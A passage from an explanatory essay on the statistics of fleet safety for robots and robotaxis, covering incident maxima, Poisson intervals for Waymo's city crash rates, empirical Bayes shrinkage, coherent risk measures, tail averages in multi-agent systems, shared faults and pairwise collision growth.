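| 10 | 2 or 3 | 78% |
| 100 | 4 or 5 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 5 or 6 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 6 or 7 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 7 or 8 | 89% |

*An asymptotic expansion for the mode of the maximum of a set* (Briggs, Song and Prellberg, 2011) shows that the maximum grows extremely slowly with the size of the set, n, and for large n almost always takes one of two neighbouring values. Even this slow growth can mislead a regulator, because the worst robot in a fleet of 10,000 will usually have more incidents than the worst in a competitor's fleet of 100 of the same model.

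Longer observation reduces the problem. If each of the 1,000 robots has an expected count of ten incidents, the highest count is about 22, roughly twice the true mean. If the expected count is 100, the highest is about 133, only a third above the mean.

Chance can also hide a robot that really is worse. If we replace one of the 1,000 robots with one that averages three incidents a year, the new robot has a higher count than every other robot in only about 6% of years. If it averages ten, this happens in about 90% of years.

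Operators tend to intervene where counts are high, which creates a second error. The 19 or so robots with four or more incidents have about 80 incidents between them. Suppose the operator sends them all for a repair that does nothing. Their expected total for the next year is about 19 incidents, because each robot still averages one a year, so the repair will seem to have cut incidents by 76%. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Road engineers have the same problem when they rebuild a junction after a bad year. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluation of Accident Analysis Methodology* (1996) addresses this bias both in ranking problem locations and in evaluating safety treatments. A robot operator could avoid it by repairing a random half of the 19 robots and comparing the two halves' incident counts the next year.

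### Two crashes in Austin

Places with little exposure tend to end up at the extremes of a ranking. In the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate exceeded the human one, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. But Waymo had no injury crashes there, so Austin was its worst city for all crashes and its best for injury crashes. Waymo had driven only 0.555 million miles in Austin, by far the shortest distance of the four cities.

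Waymo had two crashes in that distance, compared with 1.93 expected at the human rate. One crash fewer would have put its rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above.

An *exact Poisson interval* expresses this uncertainty without assuming that the count is large. The lower end uses the mean at which the probability of two or more crashes is 2.5%, which is 0.242. The upper end uses the mean at which the probability of two or fewer is 2.5%, which is 7.22. Dividing both means by 0.555 million miles gives a 95% interval of 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles. The data are therefore compatible with a rate 87% below that of human drivers and with one nearly four times as high. For other counts x, the lower mean is half the 2.5% quantile of a chi-square distribution with 2x degrees of freedom, and the upper mean is half the 97.5% quantile of one with 2x + 2. Any spreadsheet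 can calculate both.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, 84% below the human benchmark of 3.25. Those rates imply 11 crashes, compared with about 68 at the benchmark rate. The exact confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 0.26 to 0.93, so even its upper end is 71% below the benchmark.

The change from 3% more crashes to 84% fewer doesn't measure an improvement in driving, because the IIHS figure covers crashes with or without injuries, while the later one covers only injury crashes and uses a benchmark that includes Waymo's corrections.

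Comparing Waymo's later rate with the IIHS rate for human drivers' injury crashes in Austin, 1.44 per million miles, avoids those corrections. Waymo's rate is 64% lower, and the upper end of its interval is 35% lower. This comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, since police records miss some of the human drivers' injury crashes. The early data couldn't show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers in Austin, but the later data show fairly clearly that it has fewer injury crashes per mile.

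### How much does a clean record prove?

If an agent has a true rate r and works for h hours or miles, it has no incidents with probability e^(−rh). This falls to 5% when rh = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after a clean record, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r ≤ 3 / h

In the fleet of identical robots, 368 have no incidents in a year. The upper bound on each one's rate is still three incidents a year, three times its true rate. A year without incidents therefore gives very little information about any one robot.

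Waymo lists a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none in any of the three. The bound shows how different the evidence is:

| City, through June 2026 | Waymo miles (millions) | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Bound compared with benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 70% lower |
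| Austin | 21.1 | 0.142 | 0.17 | 16% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.348 | 0.22 | 58% higher |

The evidence of an improvement is strong in Los Angeles and borderline in Austin. Austin's benchmark is above the one-sided 95% bound of 3 / h but just below the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is 3.69 / h, or 0.175. In Atlanta, human drivers would also have had a fair chance of having no serious crashes, since their benchmark predicts only 1.9 over the same distance. Waymo would need to drive about 13.6 million miles there without a serious crash before the 3 / h bound fell below the human rate.

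### Testing a thousand robots at once

An operator might flag any robot with an incident count that a normal robot would have less than a 5% chance of reaching. If normal robots average one incident a year, the rule flags those with four or more (probability 1.9%). The rule is reasonable for a single robot, but in a fleet of 1,000 identical robots it produces about 19 false alarms a year.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. A robot then counts as suspicious only if a normal robot would have less than a 0.00005 probability of that result. This raises the threshold to eight incidents and cuts the chance of any false alarm in the fleet to about 1% a year.

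However, the test misses most bad robots. A robot with three times the normal rate reaches eight incidents in only about 1% of years, and one with ten times the normal rate does so in 78%. A less strict correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged robots. It suits an operator who can accept some unnecessary inspections.

More data help much more than a better threshold. If the operator waits until normal robots average ten incidents each, the corrected threshold is 25, and a robot with three times the normal rate has an 84% chance of reaching it. Waiting that long may be unacceptable if each incident injures someone. The operator could instead count more frequent, less serious events, such as near misses, but these help only if the robots with many near misses are also the ones that hurt people.

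Readers of a city table need the same caution, because they usually notice the most extreme city after seeing all the results. If Austin's underlying rate had matched Waymo's overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, it would have had about a 16% chance of two or more crashes. It would not be surprising to see a result that unlikely in one of four cities.

### Shrinking each rate toward the fleet

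A threshold only divides agents into those above it and those below it. To estimate how dangerous each agent is, statisticians use *shrinkage*, which moves each agent's observed incident rate toward the average for similar agents, and moves it further when there is less data on that agent.

The *gamma-Poisson model* does this in a few steps. It assumes that true rates vary across the fleet according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with shape a and mean a / b. Given its true rate, each robot's incidents follow a Poisson distribution. After x incidents in exposure h, the best estimate of the robot's rate is

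(a + x) / (b + h) = w · (a / b) + (1 − w) · (x / h), where w = b / (b + h)

The first form treats every robot as if it had started with *a* incidents in *b* years of work, then adds that robot's own record. The second form shows that the result is a weighted average of the fleet rate and the robot's own rate.

We can estimate a and b from the fleet's data. If all robots were equally safe, the variance of their counts would equal the mean, so any excess variance reflects real differences in safety. When every robot has worked for one year and the counts have mean m and variance s², we can estimate a as m² / (s² − m) and b as a / m.

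Suppose the 1,000 robots have a mean of 1 incident a year and a variance of 1.25. Then a = 1 / 0.25 = 4 and b = 4. A robot with six incidents in the year has an estimated rate of (4 + 6) / (4 + 1) = 2.0 incidents a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.4. A robot with no incidents has an estimated rate of 4 / 5 = 0.8. So the robot with six incidents probably has about twice the average rate, not six times. If the variance were 1.0, the counts would show no sign of real differences between robots, and every robot would get an estimate of 1. If the gamma distribution describes the fleet well, the estimate needs no further correction when the operator picks a robot because of its high count.

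Road authorities have used this method, called *empirical Bayes*, for decades to find dangerous sites. According to *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), it is part of the US Highway Safety Manual, and state transport departments use it routinely. In the paper's example, a mile of rural main road has 12 crashes in a year, while a model based on similar roads predicts four. With a weight of 0.56 on the prediction and 0.44 on the count, the estimate is about 7.5 crashes. (The formula and the example correspond to a gamma distribution with a = 5 and b = 1.25 years, but the paper's text names a different one, which would give 10.7.) On Norway's national highways, such estimates predicted later crashes better than past counts alone did.

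Robot operators could copy the way road engineers shrink each site's estimate toward the prediction for similar roads, not toward the average of all roads. They should shrink a downtown robotaxi's estimate toward the prediction for other downtown robotaxis, because shrinking it toward a citywide average would make a normal car in a difficult area look dangerous.

Engineers also check whether incidents grow in proportion to exposure. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* models about 2.9 million crashes in Ohio over 13 years and finds that crashes rise in proportion to traffic raised to a power between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the type of road. At a typical power of 0.58, twice the traffic brings only about 50% more crashes. A ranking by crashes per vehicle would therefore make busy roads look safer than quiet ones of the same design. An operator can test whether robot incidents follow the same pattern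 before dividing every count by operating hours.

### The defective robot that shrinkage hides

The method's weakness is that it attributes a very bad record mostly to bad luck, even when the robot is broken. Suppose a robot with a faulty sensor has a true rate of six incidents a year and has six in its first year. The method estimates its rate at 2.0 a year, a third of the true rate. If the operator withdraws a robot only when its estimate exceeds 3, and incidents arrive at the expected pace, this robot stays in service for about two years and eight months and has 16 incidents.

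This result is partly due to the gamma distribution, which makes extreme rates almost impossible when a = 4. Suppose instead that 999 robots in 1,000 have a rate of one incident a year and one in 1,000 has a defect that raises it to ten. The probability that a robot is defective is then 11% after six incidents in a year, 55% after seven and 93% after eight. The expected rate of the robot with eight incidents is 9.3 a year, compared with 2.4 under the gamma-Poisson model with a = b = 4.

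The count alone can't show which model is right, because the answer depends on how often robots have serious defects and how much worse a defect makes them. Maintenance records and details of the incidents may help. For example, six collisions on left turns suggest a fault much more strongly than six unrelated collisions.

Shrunken rates are therefore useful for forecasting incidents and ranking ordinary robots, but they are a poor reason to leave a robot with a bad record uninspected. In the fleet of 1,000, checking every robot with four or more incidents would take about 19 inspections a year if the robots were identical. That seems like little work for the chance to find a broken sensor early.

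### Crashes by vehicle, but not miles

To apply any of these methods to individual robotaxis, an outsider needs every car's crash count and mileage, including those of cars that never crashed. It would also help to know where each car drove and which hardware and software it had.

Crash data are available for individual cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the federal crash data, lists the first 11 characters of each car's vehicle identification number (VIN) and a "Same Vehicle ID" that links repeat crashes of the same car. Under the NHTSA rules in force since June 2025, companies must still keep the VIN field up to date.

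The federal data also include the odometer reading at the time of the crash, but this can't replace a record of miles because it covers only cars that crashed and may include miles that a human drove. Even if the mileage were accurate, leaving out the cars that didn't crash would inflate the rate. In the fleet of identical robots, those with at least one incident average 1.58 incidents each, so their data alone would overstate the true rate by 58%.

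Even without mileage, the identifier allows a rough check of whether crashes cluster on certain cars. If all cars are alike and drive equally far, and n₁ cars have one crash and n₂ have two, then about (2/3) · n₂² / n₁ cars should have three crashes. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, where n₁ is 368 and n₂ is 184, this gives 61. Many more than that would mean that crashes do cluster, although the cars involved might just drive more or work in busier districts. The check requires merging duplicate reports of the same crash first.

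California comes closest to having the missing mileage data. According to *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, requires companies in its pilot programs to report each vehicle's passenger-service miles every quarter. CPUC also collects the VIN and miles driven for each trip, so it should be able to calculate incident rates for individual cars.

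The public mostly can't identify the worst agent from incident counts. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) calls the public versions of Waymo's reports "highly redacted", though they still give monthly totals of trips and miles. Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting*, a tracker of these filings, shows identifiers for 47 vehicles in the per-vehicle reports of three small pilot operators, Nuro, WeRide and Tensor, for the second quarter of 2026. Most quarterly filings for Waymo's main service show no vehicle identifiers, and Waymo's own downloads don't give miles by car either.

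California's new rules for driverless cars require data on miles traveled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Fleet totals would be enough to calculate an average, but comparing individual cars would require a breakdown by vehicle.

Researchers could estimate the missing miles, but *Beyond Empirical Bayes* shows that doing so before analysing crashes can give the wrong answer. In a simulation, crashes were linked to traffic by a true exponent of 0.70, and 70% of the traffic figures were missing. Filling the gaps from road characteristics before analysing crashes gave an exponent of 0.39, with a narrow interval that excluded the true value. Estimating traffic and crashes together recovered 0.70.

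Even complete mileage data wouldn't show which robotaxi is most likely to injure someone. In Waymo's filings for March to May 2024, Platform Aeronaut counts 320 vehicle identifiers and about 1.93 million miles, or roughly 24,000 miles per car per year. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a car driven that much would average one injury crash about every 60 years. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about 16 injury crashes a year, with about a 12% chance that any car had two. In most years, about 16 cars would tie for worst with one crash each.

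Minor crashes and hard braking happen often enough to give more information about individual cars. The new California rules also require reports of hard braking. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) defined this, in the proposal for test vehicles, as slowing by at least 3 metres per second under strong deceleration on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A car that brakes hard unusually often may have a faulty sensor, or it may have avoided more crashes that other drivers nearly caused.

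## What do quantiles and tail averages add?

A fleet can have a good mean even if a few of its robots are dangerous, and the maximum depends so much on chance that the robot with the worst result is often no worse than the rest. Quantiles and tail averages are a compromise, because they describe the bad end of a distribution without relying on a single case. In finance, the main debate over which of the two to use was about how they behave when separate risks are added up, as a fleet operator does.

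### Four conditions for a risk measure

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties for a measure of risk and called a measure *coherent* if it has all four. Let Z be the uncertain loss an agent causes, for example in one shift, and let ρ(Z) be the figure that summarises it.

- *Monotonicity*: if Z ≤ Z′ in every possible outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that never does worse than another can't have the higher figure.
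- *Translation invariance*: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. A certain extra loss of c raises the figure by c.
- *Positive homogeneity*: ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the figure by 100.
- *Subadditivity*: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). The figure for two robots together is no higher than the sum of their separate figures.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* argues for using the four conditions in robotics by imagining a certification agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner has to deposit enough money to cover the damage it might do, and ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit. The four conditions then look like common sense. For instance, someone with two robots shouldn't have to deposit more than two people with one each would in total, since both robots are unlikely to cause their worst damage at once. The paper adds two conditions. If two losses always rise and fall together,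 the deposit for both should equal the sum of the separate deposits (*comonotone additivity*). If two robots have the same distribution of losses, their deposits should be equal (*law invariance*).

The mean, the maximum and the tail average meet all six conditions. The first two are subadditive because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and the maximum of a sum can't exceed the sum of the maxima. The tail average is subadditive because, in a pair's worst 5% of outcomes, neither robot can lose more on average than it does in its own worst 5%. The quantile meets every condition except subadditivity.

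Another popular measure in robotics, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, fails even monotonicity. In the paper's example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely conditions, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same conditions. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 against 3.44, because its one better result increases the spread. (The paper also lists this measure as failing translation invariance, which is a mistake, since adding a constant doesn't change the variance.)

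The deposit argument assumes that all harm has a price in money. Many people would reject that for injuries, and a quiet day in one warehouse doesn't make up for an injury in another. Subadditivity is useful even without this assumption, because it lets an operator add up separate figures to get a valid upper limit for the fleet. But this only works when the losses themselves add. If two robots can crash into each other, the loss from running both is more than Z + Z′, and the difference can't be calculated from their separate records.

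### Two agents that each fail 4% of the time

Suppose two independent agents each have a 4% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise lose nothing. The 95% quantile is 0 for each agent, because there is a 96% chance of no loss. The chance that at least one has a loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. This is more than 5%, so the 95% quantile of their combined loss is 100, although the separate quantiles add up to 0.

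For a single agent, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of 4 percentage points with a loss of 100 and 1 point with no loss, so the tail average is 80. For the pair, both agents fail with probability 0.16% and exactly one fails with probability 7.68%. The worst 5% then consists of 0.16 points with a loss of 200 and 4.84 points with a loss of 100. The pair's tail average is therefore 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the two agents' separate tail averages.

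The difference is larger in a fleet of 100 such agents:

| Figure | One agent | Two, independent | 100, independent | 100 with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 400 | 400 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 100 | 700 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 80 | 103.2 | 853 | 8,000 |
| Maximum | 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the last column, one fault makes all 100 agents fail together with probability 4%. Most people would consider this fleet more dangerous than one with independent failures. The mean and the maximum are the same for both fleets, and the quantile falls from 700 to 0 with the shared fault, so only the tail average shows the shared fault as worse.

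In the abstract of a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, David Heath complained that quantiles can discourage banks from diversifying and don't allow a firm to divide a risk limit among its activities. Both problems appear in the table. An operator who wants a low quantile would do better with 100 copies of one system than with 100 different ones, and a limit of 0 for each agent guarantees nothing about the fleet.

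Tail averages can be divided among agents, but the resulting limits may be very strict. The 100 separate figures add up to 8,000. That total is correct if all agents fail together, but more than nine times too high if they fail independently.

The exact definition of the tail average matters here because some outcomes are tied, as they were for Fleet B in the warehouse example. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* equates the tail average with the mean of all outcomes at or above the quantile. In this example, that formula gives 4 for each agent and 102 for the pair, so it breaks subadditivity, as the quantile does.

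### Choosing a chain of AI agents by tail risk

Quantiles can still give a valid limit for a group if the operator divides the probability of failure, instead of the loss, among the agents. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* uses this idea to choose which AI agents should carry out a task in sequence.

The method represents the possible teams as a graph. Each link is an agent that does one subtask, and each route from start to finish is a team. In every run, each agent gets a loss, such as a score for how close a drone came to an obstacle. The team's loss is the largest of these, not their sum, so two near misses count no more than one. The aim is to find the route with the lowest 1 − α quantile of the team's loss, where α is the *risk budget*, such as 10%.

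The calculation relies on the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Give agent i a share αᵢ of the budget, so that the shares add up to α. If Rᵢ is the loss of agent i and VaR_α means the 1 − α quantile, then

VaR_α(max Rᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ VaR_αᵢ(Rᵢ)

With a budget of 5%, each of the two agents in the example above would get 2.5%. The 97.5% quantile of each is 100, so the bound for the pair is also 100, which is correct.

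Equal shares are often wasteful, because an agent with consistently low losses needs very little of the budget. The algorithm therefore divides the budget into d equal parts and works through the graph from the start. For every point in the graph and every amount of budget used so far, it keeps only the best route. To extend a route, it runs the next agent n times and takes the required quantile of the sampled losses. The work grows with n(d + 1)²|V|², where |V| is the number of points. The number of routes can grow much faster. One test task with four forks in a row has 16 routes, and a task with 20 forks would have more than a million.

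The experiments used four simulated tasks: steering a point through rooms, flying a drone past obstacles, moving objects with a robot arm and carrying boxes on a limited battery. The algorithm found the same route as an exhaustive search every time. In the box task, the loss is the number of time steps for which the robot carries a box. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, the algorithm estimated the quantile at 176 steps and the exhaustive search at 175. Of 10,000 new runs, 90.9% stayed within the algorithm's estimate. With α = 0.05, the quantile was 210 steps and the tail average 246, both within 1% of the exhaustive search's estimates. On a route of eight agents through the rooms, the algorithm gave 23% of the budget to one agent and nothing to another.

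These results are much better than the mathematical guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true 1 − α − γ quantile, where

γ = |V| √( ln(2(d + 1)²|V|² / δ) / 2n )

For the task with eight-agent routes, |V| is 13, d is 100 and n is 10,000. With δ = 0.05, γ is 0.39, so an estimate of the 90% quantile is only guaranteed to reach the 51% quantile. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about 15 million samples.

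When the agents' losses are independent, the union bound raises the estimate only slightly. With unlimited samples and a very finely divided budget, the estimate is no higher than the 1 − α + α²/2 quantile of the best route. For α = 0.1, that is the 90.5% quantile instead of the 90%. If the losses are correlated, the bound still holds but can be far too high. For ten identical agents that always fail together, the method would give the 99% quantile instead of the 90%.

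The paper reports reasonable estimates up to a "correlation level" of ρ = 0.5, but this figure overstates how much correlation the method tolerates. The test builds each loss as ρC + √(1 − ρ²)Xᵢ, with C shared by all agents, so the correlation between two agents' losses is ρ², which is only 0.25 when ρ = 0.5. Agents that run on the same language model could easily be more correlated. The paper uses language models as a motivating example, but all the agents in its main experiments are controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

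### Cautious agents can make a worse team

Developers can also train a team to do well in its worst outcomes, instead of choosing among finished agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network estimates the expected *return*, or total score, of each action. A *distributional* method estimates many quantiles of the return, so the agent can choose the action with the highest average over, say, the lowest 20% of returns.

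In a team, each agent has to choose using only what it can observe, and the separate choices should match what a central planner would pick. This is easier with expected returns because they add up. Quantiles generally don't, since the median of a sum usually differs from the sum of the medians. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, prove that several earlier methods can't guarantee a match for this reason. Their own method models each quantile of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles:

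θ(ω) = Σ kᵢθᵢ(ω), with kᵢ ≥ 0

Here ω is the quantile level, for example 0.05. Because no weight is negative, an action that improves one agent's risk figure can't make the team's figure worse. Adding quantiles is exact only for quantities that rise and fall together, but the θᵢ are not real returns. Training adjusts them until their weighted sum fits the team's return, so they are not useful as safety records for individual agents. The match also requires all agents to use the same risk measure. When Shen and colleagues switched about half of the agents to a different measure, the team performed poorly, whether it was risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse.

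When each agent is cautious on its own behalf, the caution can backfire, even if all agents use the same measure. A standard example is the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters choose independently between stag and hare. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which a hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does. Hunting stag earns each hunter 5 if both do it, but a hunter who tries it alone gets −5. A hunter who maximises the expected return will hunt stag if the partner is at least 70% likely to do so. The threshold rises to 94% for a hunter who maximises the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, and to 98.5% for one who maximises the average of the worst 5%.

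Two cautious hunters are therefore likely to settle for 2 each, although hunting stag together would guarantee them 5 each. A planner who controlled both would choose stag under any of the four measures, because the risk arises only from each hunter having to guess what the other will do. Ganguly and colleagues derive the same effect for a stricter measure related to the tail average. Their experiments are harder to interpret because the paper calls the same setting risk-averse in one place and risk-seeking in another.

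Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem even without explicit risk aversion. In a small grid world, two agents that learned from expected returns mostly settled in a mediocre spot where a partner's mistake did little harm, while agents with an optimistic objective found the best spot. In a second task, balancing a ball on a shared table, the optimistic agents averaged 169.2 over ten training runs and the ordinary learners 167.1, a small difference given the ordinary learners' standard deviation of 4.1.

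Caution also doesn't help against a danger that only a teammate can see. In *MASK*, Aydın and Ceran (2026) tested this in a simulation where two groups, five agents in all, had to pass through a bottleneck at different times. The maximum score, 2.0, meant that both groups always reached the goal. RiskQ, which gives each agent only its own observations, scored between 0.2 and 0.6. A new method that also optimises the tail average, but lets four of the five agents broadcast what they see at each step, reached 2.0. The risk measure doesn't explain the improvement, because a method based on expected returns also reached 2.0 with full communication and failed without it.

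Power grids offer a more practical case for measuring the whole team's risk. In *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated neighbouring local grids that buy electricity through lines with a limited total capacity. Each purchase may be reasonable by itself, but some customers lose power if the total exceeds the limit. The best plan for the group can require one local grid to run an expensive gas turbine, which it would avoid if it considered only its own costs. The researchers trained the agents on the group's tail risk and gave them a shared memory, which together reduced the risk of power cuts by 84.5%.

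### Rare harm and the choice of cut-off

The tail average adds no information beyond the mean when the chance of any loss is at most α, the share of outcomes in the tail. The tail then contains every loss, so its average is the mean loss divided by α and ranks agents exactly as the mean does.

For example, at Waymo's current rate, a robotaxi that drives 24,000 miles a year has about a 1.6% chance of an injury crash in that year. The 95% quantile is zero crashes, and the average of the worst 5% of car-years is 0.32 crashes, 20 times the mean. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, the chance over the same distance is 8.6%, so the 95% quantile is one crash. The 90% quantile is zero for both Waymo and the human drivers, although their rates differ by a factor of 5.6.

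A more extreme cut-off would make the tail average informative again, but it would require far more data. An operator needs 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one from the worst 5%. For the worst 1% it takes 299 runs, and for the worst 0.1% almost 3,000. Even then, one observation is far too few to estimate an average, especially if the worst losses vary widely.

Another problem with tail averages is that a robot can meet the limit in each city or kind of weather and still fail overall. Suppose the average loss over its worst two-thirds of shifts must be at most 10. On rainy days its three equally likely losses are 20, 0 and 0, and on dry days they are 15, 5 and 5. The worst two average 10 in both cases, so it just passes. But if half of its shifts are on rainy days, the worst four of the six equally likely losses are 20, 15, 5 and 5, which average 11.25, so it fails overall.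 This can't happen with a quantile, because if at most 5% of shifts exceed the limit in each city, at most 5% exceed it in all cities together.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* discusses a similar reversal in decisions made over several steps. The paper recommends applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end, but concedes that the resulting number is harder to interpret. For a published safety report, it seems simpler to calculate the fleet's tail average directly from all outcomes than to infer it from each city's results.

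The advantage of a tail average is clearest when some failures are much worse than others. In another example from the same paper, one robot causes a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. A second causes a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion with the same probabilities. The 70% quantile is 2 for the first robot and 1.99 for the second, so a planner using the quantile would choose the robot that might cause a loss of 10 billion. The average of the worst 30% is about 2.7 for the first robot and 6.7 billion for the second. According to the paper, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced the quantile with the tail average for market risk in 2014.

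Designers of robot planners often prefer to limit the probability of a bad event, which is equivalent to limiting a quantile. This makes sense for collisions if every collision counts as equally bad, and it avoids having to decide how bad the worst one would be. The maximum suits low-level control tasks, such as keeping a robot arm on a planned path. It is usually too strict a target for a whole vehicle, because a car can rule out every crash only by not driving.

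## If every agent meets its limit, is the whole fleet safe?

A fleet can be dangerous even if every agent meets its limit. Limiting each agent's failure probability also caps the expected number of failures in the fleet, but that cap rises with every agent the operator adds. The limit doesn't determine whether failures happen one at a time or all on the same day, and it may not cover harm that arises only when agents interact. Regulators of aviation and hazardous industries therefore set separate limits for the risk to one person and the total risk.

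### A thousand agents that each fail once in 10,000 days

Suppose a fleet has n agents, and agent i has a probability pᵢ of a serious failure on any given day. Expected values add up whether or not the failures are related, so

expected failures per day = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If every agent meets a limit L, the fleet can expect at most nL failures a day.

By the union bound, the same sum is also an upper limit on the fleet failure probability. There is a lower limit too. The fleet has a failure whenever its worst agent does, so

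highest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that at least one fails that day can be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. If the agents fail independently, it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If one shared fault causes every failure, it is 0.01%, but then all 1,000 agents fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases.

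An operator can also calculate each agent's limit from a target for the fleet. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% a day, it can give each of the 1,000 agents a daily limit of 1 in 100,000. That limit works however the failures are related, and assuming they are independent would allow a limit only 0.5% higher. If the fleet grows to 10,000 agents, the same target requires a limit of 1 in a million for each.

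### Some faults are shared

Most fleets have both independent and shared faults. One robot's wheel may break while the others keep working, but a bad software update can stop them all. The *beta-factor model* describes the mix with a single number, β, the share of each agent's failure probability that comes from shared faults. Nuclear engineers introduced it in the 1970s for backup equipment such as duplicate pumps, which are of little use if the same fault disables both.

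In the model, a shared fault makes all agents fail with probability βp, and each agent also fails from its own faults with probability (1 − β)p. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ

With 1,000 agents and p = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Share of risk from shared faults (β) | Chance of at least one failure a day | Average time between failures of the whole fleet | Expected failures a day |
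|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | practically never | 0.1 |
| 1% | 9.4% | 2,700 years | 0.1 |
| 10% | 8.6% | 270 years | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 55 years | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.01% | 27 years | 0.1 |

A small β hardly changes the chance of at least one failure but greatly increases the chance of many failures at once. The chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is about 2 in 10¹⁷ if failures are independent, but 1 in a million if β is 1%.

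Operating records give little information about β. In three years, 1,000 agents provide about 1.1 million agent-days of evidence on separate faults, but only 1,095 days of evidence on a fault that would hit every agent at once. By the 3 / h rule for clean records, three years without such an event show only that its chance is below about 0.27% a day, which is 27 times the limit for each agent. An operator who has seen 110 separate failures in that time will calculate a rate of 1 in 10,000 a day for each agent and may conclude that the agents meet their limit, although the data can't rule out a much higher risk from a shared fault. Deliberate tests of likely causes, such as a lost network connection or a corrupted map, give better evidence than more years of operation without a shared failure.

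The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared fault disables every agent, when many such faults affect only some. Suppose one fault strikes once in 1,000 days and has a 1% chance of disabling each agent, while another strikes once in 100,000 days and disables them all. Both add 1 in 100,000 to each agent's daily risk, but when they strike, the first stops about ten of the 1,000 agents and the second stops all of them.

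Operators can reduce the size of the worst event by running different software on different parts of the fleet. If the 1,000 agents form ten groups with unrelated software, and every fault is shared within its group, the chance that any agent fails on a given day rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Each event involves 100 agents instead of 1,000, so the expected number of agent failures is still 0.1 a day.

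Whether that is an improvement depends on how the damage grows with the number of failures. Suppose robotaxis fail by stopping in the road, and a city can tow 50 an hour. If 1,000 stop at once, they wait about ten hours on average, or 10,000 vehicle-hours in total. Ten separate events with 100 cars each total 1,000 vehicle-hours. Shared faults have already stopped many robotaxis at once, so there is a practical reason to prefer varied software, or at least to release updates in stages. But each version then gets less testing on the road, which could raise p.

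### Collisions, queues and blocked roads

Tests of single agents can also miss harm that arises only when two or more agents are present. A robot tested alone can't collide with another robot, even if it would respond badly to one.

A fleet of n agents has n(n − 1) / 2 possible pairs, so doubling a large fleet roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Suppose any two robots in a warehouse have a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of colliding with each other. Ten robots make 45 pairs and have a collision about every 2,200 hours. A hundred robots in the same building make 4,950 pairs and have one about every 20 hours. With ten times as many robots, collisions are 110 times as frequent, although no robot has become worse at its job.

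Collisions grow this fast only if the robots share the same space. If the operator makes the building ten times as large, each robot meets about as many others as before, and collisions grow roughly in proportion to the number of robots. A traffic controller that keeps robots apart could reduce them further.

A limit for each agent can still cover such collisions if the operator counts them where the robots work. In the warehouse example, each robot has n − 1 possible partners, so its collision rate is (n − 1) / 100,000 per hour. With a limit of one collision per 2,000 hours for each robot, the building can hold at most 51 robots. The limit for each agent therefore also limits the size of the fleet, which a test of one robot alone could not show.

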